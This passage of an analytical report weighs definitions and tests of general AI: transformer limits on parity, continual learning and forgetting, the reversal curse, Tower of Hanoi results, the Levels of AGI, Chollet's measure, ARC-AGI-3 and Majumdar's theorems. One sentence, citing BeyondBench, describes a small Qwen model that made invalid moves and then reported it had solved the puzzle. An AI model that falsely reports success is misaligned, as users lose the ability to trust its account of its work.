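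That conclusion seems too strong, at least under the criterion. When points lie exactly on a line, only one combination of slope and intercept fits them, so that solution also has zero volume, yet training can get as close to it as one likes. A ceiling depends on where training leads, not on the odds of starting at the solution. For parity, though, there is further evidence that training doesn't lead to the solution. According to *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), any weights that compute parity on long strings sit in a very steep valley, where a small change ruins the solution, and the valley gets steeper as the strings get longer. By contrast, Kövér and colleagues reliably trained transformers to tell whether a string has more ones than zeros. In the terms used earlier, parity suffers from optimisation error, possibly the permanent kind.

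*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that writing down intermediate results also lets a one-layer transformer learn parities by the usual gradual adjustment of its weights. The model first learns the parities of pairs of bits, then of pairs of pairs, and so on, so the number of training rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of bits.

Li and colleagues tested a harder problem, equivalent to watching someone shuffle five cups many times and saying where one ended up. Small transformers that had to answer immediately were right about 20 percent of the time, no better than guessing, while those that wrote down the arrangement after each shuffle learned the task. To check whether the written steps helped only by giving the network more information during training, they also trained networks to predict the intermediate arrangements without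 being able to read them back. These networks did better than those trained on answers alone but much worse than those that used written steps, especially when they had few layers.

In this experiment, the researchers designed the steps and supplied them as training examples. A model that had to discover useful steps by itself might never find them. The written steps remove a barrier in the architecture, but the model still depends on its training to use them.

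### Learning after release

Every language model has a learning rule, but developers usually stop running it before release. If a user corrects a chatbot on Monday, the chatbot has the same weights on Tuesday. As with the frozen chess transformer, whether this is a barrier depends on which system one judges. It also depends on whether something else can substitute for the missing weight changes.

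A frozen model can still learn within a conversation. For example, it can start playing an invented card game after someone explains the rules. In a 2022 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer with fixed weights that carries out any TC⁰ circuit described in its prompt. With unlimited written steps, a frozen transformer could imitate a universal Turing machine, and so run any learning program that someone gave it. This argument has the same weakness as the one about a person who carries out Levin search on paper, and it doesn't show that any trained model has learned a difficult subject this way.

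The window also holds far fewer tokens than a model learns from in training. *TFGN* (2026), which proposes a new method of continual training, argues that long windows can't replace continual training, because developers update their flagship models with something like a trillion tokens at a time. A trillion tokens would fill about four million windows of 256,000 tokens.

Notes kept outside the context window remove the limit on storage, though the model has to write useful notes and find them again. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents with frozen weights that could keep what they learned in an external store. On one run of 23 tasks, apparently with four attempts at each, Mistral Large succeeded in 2 of 92 attempts without a store and in 22 with one. Claude Sonnet 5, using a different kind of store, went from 13 successes to 19. The stores helped, but most attempts still failed, and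 results on a few tasks were worse than without a store. These numbers are too small to show whether the agents would have continued to improve with more experience.

Changing the weights can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, which *Beyond Static Models* (2026) defines as a sharp drop in performance on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones. *TFGN* reports that a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, after training on prose, then Python code, then mathematics, responded to requests for prose with Python code. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as models get larger.

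O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, studied forgetting on a smaller scale by training invented facts into a Qwen3 model one at a time. Whichever training method they used, how well the model retained an earlier fact depended on the data used to teach it later ones. Even when the model no longer produced a fact, the probabilities it assigned to possible answers still showed traces of it, so some apparent forgetting is a failure to retrieve. Both findings suggest that the way people train these models is a large part of the problem.

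The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old data into the new training. *TFGN* describes the problem as unsolved for a model with about nine billion weights when replay isn't allowed. That restriction makes sense for a company that can't keep all its old data, but the criterion doesn't impose it. Stone's nearest-neighbour rule keeps every example it has ever seen, and nobody objects to that. Replay is still limited, because a network of fixed size can store only so much, however carefully people train it. Some methods add new weights for new tasks, and this growth counts as memory if the design includes it from the start.

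The criterion applies to each domain separately, so forgetting one domain while learning another does not necessarily create a ceiling. A model that forgot French every time it learned chess could still approach the best possible performance in both, though never at the same time. Forgetting creates a ceiling only in domains that need many skills at once, such as running a hospital.

Some researchers consider the lack of continual learning a structural limit. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn to imitate text and don't learn from the consequences of their actions. He concluded that machines that learn from experience will need a different foundation. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel a month later that models don't remember what people tell them, but he counted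 this among several problems that were difficult but tractable.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) supports the view that frozen weights are an engineering problem, and partly an administrative one. It argues that the main obstacle to updating a released model is the loss of certification, not computing time. Benchmark reports, safety reviews and integration tests all apply to one exact set of weights, so each change would mean redoing them. If so, developers freeze weights largely so that they know what they have released.

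Sutton's objection is partly about what models learn from, and developers already train them on the results of their own actions, for example by rewarding programs that pass tests. Nothing in a transformer's layers prevents this training from continuing after release. But nobody seems to have demonstrated a large model that keeps learning and improving over years of use.

Periodic retraining avoids much of the difficulty. A developer can collect new data, retrain the model and release a new version every few months. The system that improves is then the model together with its training process, as with upgrades that pool the experience of many copies. That larger system may not face this barrier.

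### Three reported limits

People have often taken surprising failures as evidence that language models had reached a limit of their architecture. Three of the best-known cases had quite different outcomes.

The first was the reversal curse, in which models seemed unable to make one of the simplest inferences, from "A is B" to "B is A". In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When they asked the models who had composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the right name was no more likely than a random one. GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time.

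But the same models can reverse a fact that appears in their prompt, so their layers can make the inference. They lack a way to retrieve a fact from their weights in the direction opposite to the one they learned. In 2024, Golovneva and colleagues reduced the problem by also training models on reversed text. In 2025, Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, a transformer that fills in missing words anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one, and it beat GPT-4o at supplying the previous line of a poem. The finding stands for models that learn only to predict the next word, but it concerns that training method, not the transformer architecture.

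The second case was multi-step composition. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues gave models problems that break down into many dependent steps, including long multiplication and logic puzzles. GPT-4 got 59 percent of products of two three-digit numbers right, but only 4 percent with four digits. They also trained GPT-3 models on a huge number of examples, and these models did well on problems of the sizes they had seen but failed on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers match fragments of problems they have seen before instead of learning the general procedure, and argued that small errors would multiply as problems got longer. Merrill and Sabharwal wrote in their 2023 paper that GPT-4 did worse on these problems as the chain of dependent steps got deeper.

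The claim soon failed for multiplication. In 2024, Deng, Choi and Shieber started with a small GPT-2 model that wrote out its working, then gradually removed the written steps during further training. The final model multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99 percent accuracy without writing any steps, while standard training failed beyond four digits. Later that year, Deng found that OpenAI's o1, which reasons in writing before it answers, handled products of up to nine digits with decent accuracy, while GPT-4o struggled beyond four. The theorems had never ruled this out. Li and colleagues mention that multiplication is in TC⁰, so even a single pass may be able to do it if the precision is sufficient. The barrier was again in the training. Accumulating errors are still a fair concern, but they also affect anyone who does a long calculation without checking it.

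The third case, in June 2025, attracted the most attention. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers used four kinds of puzzle with adjustable difficulty to test models that reason at length before answering. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. Models that solved small puzzles failed completely on larger ones. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that performance on the Tower of Hanoi fell sharply at around eight disks, and that the models also wrote less when the puzzles became too hard. Many readers took these results as proof that the models couldn't really reason.

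Some of the failures were caused by flaws in the test. In River Crossing, where several pairs have to cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom, the researchers included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. These puzzles have no solution, so every model was bound to fail them.

The Tower of Hanoi results are harder to explain away. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which several models, asked for a program to print the 15-disk solution, wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Listing all 32,767 moves at ten tokens each would have exceeded a 256,000-token window. But eight disks take only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, so a lack of space can't explain why models failed there. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* also found that models struggled with around eight disks when they could work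 through the puzzle in stages.

Small errors explain more, because a model must get each move right 99.7 percent of the time to have an even chance of solving the eight-disk puzzle, and about 99.998 percent of the time for 15 disks. The Apple researchers tested whether random token choice caused the mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent of eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine disks with this randomness, and failed at eight without it. This shows that randomness was not the main cause, but a model that always makes its most likely move can still make mistakes, and will repeat them every time. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small Qwen model that made 22 correct moves with seven disks, then tried to put a large disk on a smaller one. It continued making invalid moves until move 63, when it reported that it had solved the puzzle, which takes 127 moves.

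None of this suggests a limit in the architecture. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi depends only on the current position and a simple rule, so writing out the steps makes the puzzle easy. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues used a small version of GPT-4.1 to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. They asked for one move at a time, gave the model the strategy and current position with each request, and chose each move by a vote among several answers. If a single answer is wrong 1 percent of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time.

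The claim that reasoning models of mid-2025 failed on these puzzles without help still stands, except for the puzzles that were impossible to solve. Meyerson and colleagues designed the division into single moves and the voting, so the million moves depended on their design as well as on the model. To meet the criterion by itself, a model would have to learn to break up and check its own work, which the theorems don't rule out.

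## Judging by present performance or by the capacity to improve

Theorists can prove things about transformers because they know exactly how a transformer works, but most people who have to judge an AI system have only a record of what it has done. Many researchers think this record is also the right thing to judge. They consider a system general if it already does most of what people can do.

### The case for judging performance

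People can observe performance, but they can only infer a capacity to improve. They can also check a claim about performance by sampling. Suppose a system passes all 300 of the tasks picked at random from a huge collection. If it failed 1 percent of the whole collection, it would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing all 300, so its real failure rate is probably below 1 percent. Passing more tests, however many, wouldn't give similar information about what the system could learn from ten more years of practice.

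Performance also determines how a system affects the world. A program takes over someone's job because of what it can do now. An employer would be right to ignore the slow learner that needs 57 years of daily practice to match people, even though it can improve without limit. Levin search can't translate a menu, despite its enormous scope.

Performance definitions can even cover learning, by treating it as one more task. An examiner can teach a system an invented card game and then see how well it plays. If a supposed ability to learn never shows up in such tests, nobody has much reason to believe it exists. So a defender of these definitions can claim that they cover every detectable part of general intelligence.

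This is a strong case, but it depends on choosing the right tasks, and people have chosen badly before. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports that in 1958 three researchers, Newell and Simon among them, called chess "the intellectual game par excellence". They thought that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. They admitted that such a machine might work by some quite different and perhaps simple method, as a wheel does the job of a leg, but they saw no such method in prospect. Deep Blue did use a very different method, and it lacked the many other abilities that people who play chess well usually have.

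### The Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, introduced a much-discussed scheme called the Levels of AGI. It rates a system by performance, meaning how it compares with people at a task, and by generality, meaning the range of tasks in which it reaches a given standard. Their table gives examples, which date from 2023:

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
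|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | people doing online piecework |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none yet |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
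| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaZero, Stockfish | none yet |

To earn a general rating at a given level, a system has to meet that level's standard on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at Level 2 but did most other things at Level 1, so they rated as "Emerging AGI". The table also lists language models as competent narrow systems for the few tasks they did well. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports only that narrow rating and wrongly concludes that Morris and colleagues denied the models any level of AGI.

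The calculator is an odd entry because it beats everyone at arithmetic, so by performance alone it belongs at Level 5 beside Stockfish. Morris and colleagues say that a definition should consider what a system can do, not how it does it. But it is hard to see what separates a calculator from Stockfish except how they work, or perhaps how much intelligence the task seems to require.

Their principle of "potential, not deployment" differs from the criterion of unrestricted scope, although the two sound alike. Under this principle, a system counts as AGI once someone has demonstrated that it can do the tasks, even if legal or social obstacles keep it out of use. A program has potential in this sense if a laboratory test has shown that it could do an accountant's job, but not if it would still have to learn the job over the next year. Reachable performance, by contrast, includes everything a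 program could come to do.

However, the Levels also require a general system to handle "metacognitive" tasks, such as learning new skills, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. The definition therefore measures a capacity to improve, but only to the extent that a test can elicit it.

Morris and colleagues offered no benchmark and left open which tasks should count and how many a system must pass. They expected the required share to be very high but probably below 100 percent, since people fail at some things too. A system could therefore reach every level even if there were some tasks it could never do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this scheme in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) because it makes generality all or nothing, and that they proposed five degrees of generality instead.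 Their objection also applies to unrestricted scope.

Even the tests of present performance are far from complete. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google, argues that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

### The ten-domain score

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set a more exact standard, defining AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. To measure this, they adapted the tests psychologists use on people. They followed Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities based on over a century of test results. They chose ten abilities, gave each 10 points, and reserved the name AGI for a score of 100 percent.

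| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information and retain it, is the closest of the ten abilities to what the criterion requires, but it is worth only a tenth of the score. A system that learned nothing lasting from experience but did everything else as well as an educated adult would score 90 percent, which looks close to general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that such a system would still not meet the definition, which requires parity across the whole profile.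 The paper also notes that the underlying theory arose independently of any verdict on AI, but that somebody had to choose how to adapt and weight the tests for machines and should disclose those choices.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the results so that zeros lower the score more. In general knowledge, GPT-4 had full marks in four subjects and zero in culture. The ordinary average is 80 percent. The geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, is given as 6.3 percent. An exact geometric mean would be zero, so the calculation apparently replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. With an exact geometric mean of the ten abilities, GPT-5 would score zero.

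A geometric mean is closer in spirit to the criterion, which a system fails if it has a ceiling anywhere. But a temporary zero lowers the mean as much as a permanent one. A pupil who has had no history lessons would lose nearly all of their score, then regain it after a term of them.

### Whether current models already qualify

Some authors think language models already have general intelligence. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compared them with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now considered the first general-purpose electronic computer, although later computers far outdid it. Like the criterion, this comparison separates generality from performance. But ENIAC was general because people could program it to do other things, and under the criterion those new abilities would count as the programmers' achievement. Morris and colleagues objected for a different reason, replying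 that a model that can write code or do mathematics but isn't reliably correct doesn't perform well enough for its breadth to make it an AGI.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made the fullest version of the argument in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. They started from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Johnson, who reported on the comment for the University of California, they think general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every task, resemblance to a human mind, or superintelligence.

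Chen and colleagues then weigh evidence in three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues say that leading language models have met the lower two, which is more than we require of a person before crediting them with general intelligence. As Johnson notes, another group at the same university found that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they chose the actual human.

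They argue that general intelligence can't require universality, because humans are the standard example of it and no individual human can do everything. For example, no person can control eight arms independently the way an octopus can.

This follows if humans are general. Under the criterion, that is an open question, and the octopus example might even count against humans, because a human body lacks the outputs for that task. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who commented on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, pointed out the assumption that humans are general. Chen and colleagues call it coherent to hold that nobody, humans included, has general intelligence, but they set that view aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. So they and a defender of the criterion could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether GPT-5 is general, because they take "general"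 to mean about as broad as a person, while the defender takes it to mean without limits.

Critics often say that children learn a concept from a few examples while a language model needs vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery is as good as one who took one year. Another commenter, Elisa Freschi, found this unconvincing because the gap between an infant and a language model is so large that it suggests two different processes. Under the criterion of unrestricted scope, even a gap that large matters only if there is also a limit to what the slower learner can eventually learn.

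The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a more basic objection to judging by behaviour. In principle, a large enough look-up table could produce a suitable reply to anything a person typed, and nobody would call the table intelligent. The table would be absurdly large, since an alphabet of 30 symbols allows about 10^1,477 messages of 1,000 characters, and the visible universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin replies that the table's size is irrelevant because his example is about what intelligence means. He concludes that it matters how a system produces its answers, and that it is reasonable to trust the same behaviour more when it comes from a human brain.

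The table also fails the criterion, for reasons that require no theory of understanding. A table that covers messages of up to 1,000 characters has no answer to one of 1,001 and no way to add an entry. A performance test limited to shorter messages would not reveal either limitation.

### Verdicts on a chess engine, a child and a language model

None of these researchers set out to grade children, but one can apply their rules to the child who learned chess this morning.

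| Standard | Stockfish | The child | A language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | superhuman but narrow | Level 1 at most in most subjects | Emerging AGI (2023 models) |
| Ten-domain score | close to 0% | well below 100% | 57% (GPT-5) |
| Chen and colleagues | not general | general, as people are | general |
| Unrestricted scope | fails | undecided, but fails if domains may have tight deadlines | fails if its weights and memory are fixed, otherwise undecided |

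All four agree about Stockfish, so the child is the more useful case for choosing between them. She might well score below GPT-5 on the ten domains, since she knows no calculus and little history. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to define human-level AI and took an educated adult as their model, so this isn't a mistake for their purpose. But it would be strange to conclude that she becomes generally intelligent during secondary school, since her schooling adds skills to a mind that could already acquire them.

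The table also shows that the criterion gives a definite answer only for a system whose limits someone can derive from its design. It leaves other systems, including the language model, undecided, which is little help to a regulator who has to rule by a deadline. Performance definitions do give an answer about the language model, though they don't agree on it.

### Doing and learning to do

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by two questions. One is whether the system must be able to do tasks already or only to learn them. The other is which tasks count. Their scheme has room for eight kinds of definition, and several of the ones discussed so far fit into it like this:

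| Which tasks | Can do them | Can learn to do them |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Legg and Hutter's measure | unrestricted scope |
| Anything important | | Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal |
| Anything humans can do | the ten-domain score | Shanahan's definition |
| Important things humans can do | OpenAI's charter | |

Two definitions in the table are new to this report, and Morris and colleagues quote both. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2015 the AI researcher Murray Shanahan described an artificial intelligence that isn't specialised for particular tasks but "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". A newly built machine that knew nothing could meet Shanahan's definition but not OpenAI's.

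Goldfeder and colleagues propose three tests for a definition. It must be feasible, so that a system could in theory meet it; consistent, so that a definition presented as general really is general; and assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They find that every established definition fails at least one test. They argue that human-based definitions aren't consistent, because humans aren't general, and that definitions covering everything computable aren't feasible, because energy is finite.

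Their survey of definitions lists OpenAI's definition twice. It is marked not assessable under OpenAI's name and not consistent under that of Morris and colleagues, who only quoted it. The survey also attributes to Morris and colleagues a definition of AGI as broad generality combined with performance at or above human level, but in their scheme AGI starts at Level 1, where the standard is an unskilled human.

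By these tests, unrestricted scope is consistent, since it exempts no domain. The argument about finite energy doesn't rule it out, because that argument applies only to a fixed budget. Its main weakness is assessability. Goldfeder and colleagues say that any definition based on learning has an obvious measure, the speed at which a system adapts to new tasks. But speed doesn't show how good the system will eventually become. After ten rounds of practice, the learner that never got past 60 percent was well ahead of the one that eventually approached 100. Somebody also has to choose the new tasks, so a test of adaptation needs the same ever-growing list that Goldfeder and colleagues criticize in performance definitions.

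### What a plateau can show

If adaptation speed can't reveal a ceiling, perhaps a long halt in progress can. Suppose a system's score in some domain rises for two years and then stays at 60 percent. A ceiling would explain this, but so would several other things:

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| Too little data, practice or computing time | increase all of them together |
| Nobody has worked on the problem | see what happens when a team tries |
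| Training that misses a solution within reach | teach the same material in easier steps |
| Errors in the test | have experts solve the questions independently |
| Chance in the task itself | work out the best possible score |
| A ceiling | derive the level from the architecture |

A faulty test can make systems appear to have reached a limit. If 8 percent of the official answers are wrong, a perfect system will score only 92 percent, and each new system that comes close to that score will add to the impression that the last few points are out of reach. Faulty puzzles and poor training both contributed to the reported limits of language models, and in each case the scores alone looked like evidence about the architecture.

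The check on training must distinguish easier lessons from a different learning rule, because the criterion counts lessons as a resource and the learning rule as part of the architecture. The original system had no ceiling at 60 percent if easier lessons get it past that point, but it did have one if only a different learning rule would.

A plateau is convincing evidence of a design limit when it appears at a level that someone predicted from the design. Algebra shows that a single threshold unit can get at most three of the four XOR cases right. If a thousand units with different starting weights all stop at 75 percent, there is no reason to suspect the data, though the algebra was enough without the experiment. Without such a derivation, researchers can still change one component and keep the resources the same. If a larger memory moves the plateau and more data doesn't, memory is the likely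 cause.

It is easier to refute a ceiling with scores than to establish one. If a system reliably scores 65 percent, the claim that it can't exceed 60 is false. Any remaining ceiling must lie between the system's score and the best possible score, so a record close enough to the best possible can practically rule out a ceiling in that domain.

A finite record can't show that a system can learn every domain, because it can't cover them all. Some records still support a claim of wide scope. If engineers finish a design, other people then choose fifty very different domains, and the system learns each of them without modification, a narrow architecture becomes a poor explanation of its success. This result is evidence about domains like those fifty, but only weak evidence about a domain as unusual as vision through a scrambled optic nerve.

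### Chollet's measure of learning

Chollet tried to make the capacity to learn measurable, in the same 2019 paper that warned about buying skill with data. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a *scope* of tasks, relative to what the system started with, what it experienced, and how much generalisation the tasks required. Leaving out some detail, each task in the scope adds

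ω × θ × GD / (P + E)

to the total. Here θ is the skill the system reaches and ω is the value someone places on reaching it. The other quantities are amounts of information, measured as shares of the shortest program that performs the task at that level:

- P, for priors, is the share already built into the system.
- E, for experience, is the relevant new information that the system receives while it practises.
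- GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share that neither the system's starting state nor the best solution to its training cases would supply.

Suppose the shortest program for a task has 1,000 bits, and GD is 0.5. One learner starts with 200 of those bits built in and absorbs everything useful in its practice, so it needs only the other 800. P + E is (200 + 800) / 1,000 = 1, and GD divided by that is 0.5. A second learner also starts with 200 bits but forgets most of what it encounters, so it needs 3,800 bits from practice before it succeeds. P + E is then 4, and the result is 0.125. Deep Blue scores almost zero on chess, however well it plays, because its engineers built in nearly everything it needed and left almost no generalising to do.

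The formula comes in two versions. One sets a sufficient level of skill for each task and measures how efficiently the system reaches it. The other uses the system's *potential*, the highest skill it reaches under any *curriculum*, which is Chollet's word for a sequence of training experiences. Potential is close to reachable performance, so his framework contains nearly everything the criterion needs. But he uses it differently, because in his formula lower potential reduces the score and efficiency can more than make up for it. If the quick learner in the example can never get beyond a skill of 0.6 and the forgetful one eventually reaches 1, the quick one still scores higher, with 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 against 0.125 (with ω set at 1).

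Chollet also lets people choose the scope, and thinks it sensible to choose one close to human concerns. He considers human intelligence general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call that a contradiction in terms, but it seems more like an honest admission that the scope of his measure has to be limited.

No one can calculate these quantities exactly, because the length of the shortest program is incomputable. Chollet therefore also proposed a practical test called ARC, a set of visual puzzles, each with its own rule and a few examples from which to infer it. He intended the puzzles to be new to whoever took the test, so that no one could acquire skill at them in advance.

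### ARC-AGI-3

The third version of the test, described by the ARC Prize Foundation in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces the puzzles with small interactive environments that come without instructions. The player must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as success, and the score depends partly on how many actions this takes compared with people. Human testers could solve every environment. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.50 percent.

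In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the test with two *harnesses*. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its actions. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The ARC Prize Foundation, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models and says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI.

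Scores rose from 0.50 to 62.7 percent within six months, so the March scores did not mark a permanent limit on AI systems. The gain came from a new model that OpenAI built, not from a single system improving, so it reflects the process that produces models. The test can't show how much of the gain came from engineers and how much from training.

The way the software handled the model's memory can explain the 37-point difference between the two September results. Both came from one model on one day, so extra learning by Astra can't be the reason. If nobody had tried another harness, the score of 62.7 percent would have looked like a plateau, even though the same weights could do far better. Whether the second harness removed a ceiling depends on whether the context features count as part of the system. If they do, Astra with them is a different system from Astra without them.

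The 99.9 percent score leaves almost no room for a ceiling on this test, but there could still be one on other tasks. The environments are small enough for a person to master in one sitting, so a full score shows that a system can work out unfamiliar rules quickly, which Deep Blue could never have done. It doesn't show that the system could become a good surgeon over ten years, or that it would remember the environment next week. Because the scale is based on human performance, a full score also may not be the best possible performance.

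### Majumdar's theorems

One might hope that a better test would settle whether a system is general without qualification. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no test could, since the claim itself has no definite meaning. He defines AGI by nine conditions, which include breadth, adaptation to new tasks, transfer from old ones and calibrated confidence. All of them depend on four things that someone has to specify: a family of tasks, a distribution that determines how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources. Breadth, for instance, requires that

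Pr(performance ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the task is drawn at random from the distribution, θ is the pass mark, and δ is the share of failures allowed.

His first theorem is that an agent can be an AGI under one distribution and not under another. He proves it by comparing a distribution made up entirely of a task the agent does well with one made up entirely of a task it does badly. Any measure that averages over tasks depends on the distribution in this way, which is a good reason to be cautious about reporting a single score for generality.

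Generality can still be defined without a distribution. Majumdar also proves that, for a finite list of tasks, an agent's lowest average over all distributions equals its score on its worst task. If an agent scores 90 percent on one task and 30 percent on another, its average depends on how the tasks are weighted, and putting all the weight on the second task lowers it to 30 percent. So being good under every distribution means being good at every task. Majumdar grants that this requirement is well-defined but thinks it unsuitable, because adding one task that the agent fails would change the verdict. That consequence is acceptable under the unrestricted-scope criterion, which requires that an agent have no ceiling in any domain, however often each domain comes up.

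Majumdar also argues that AGI is fragile because an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can destroy it, but his proof shows this only for an agent that is already at the limit of failures the definition allows. Suppose the definition allows 5 percent failures and an agent passes every task it usually meets. If a task it always fails now makes up 1 percent of the total, the agent still passes 99 percent and still qualifies. It stops qualifying only when the new task exceeds 5 percent. His theorem on robustness has a similar flaw, because the proof treats any chance of a large drop in performance as a violation, even when the definition allows some chance of one.

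A further result concerns evidence. If an agent learns from n sample tasks, the expected difference between its average score on those tasks and on new ones is at most

√(2I / n),

where I is the amount of information that the agent retains about the particular sample. Majumdar takes this to mean that when I is small, good results on the sample can't establish wide transfer. The formula implies the opposite. When I is small the two averages must be close, so the results are a good guide to new tasks. They become unreliable when I is large, as it is for a system that has memorised the answers, which is the case Chollet worried about.

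Majumdar's last result, that no system can verify its own generality, is of the best-known kind. It relies on Rice's theorem from 1953, which says that no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Majumdar assumes that agents and tasks have finite descriptions, that a computer can simulate their interaction, and that some agents are AGIs and some aren't. He concludes that no program can correctly sort all agents into AGIs and others, so no agent contains a program that does.

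His own limit on agents' computing time makes this doubtful. The proof of Rice's theorem uses programs that first run some arbitrary computation, however long it takes, and agents with a fixed time limit can't do that. If every run must end within the limit, and a computer can simulate and score it, then one can estimate an agent's pass rate as accurately as one likes by running it on enough tasks. Only an agent whose pass rate is exactly on the borderline would remain undecided.

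The theorem does hold for agents without such a limit, but it shows only that no procedure can be right about every agent. Someone may still be able to prove a claim about a particular one. Similarly, no program can decide for all programs whether they stop, yet anyone can see that a program that prints one word and ends will stop. For ceilings, Stone proved that one particular rule learns without a ceiling in every domain of the kind he considered, and a computer could run his rule and check his proof.
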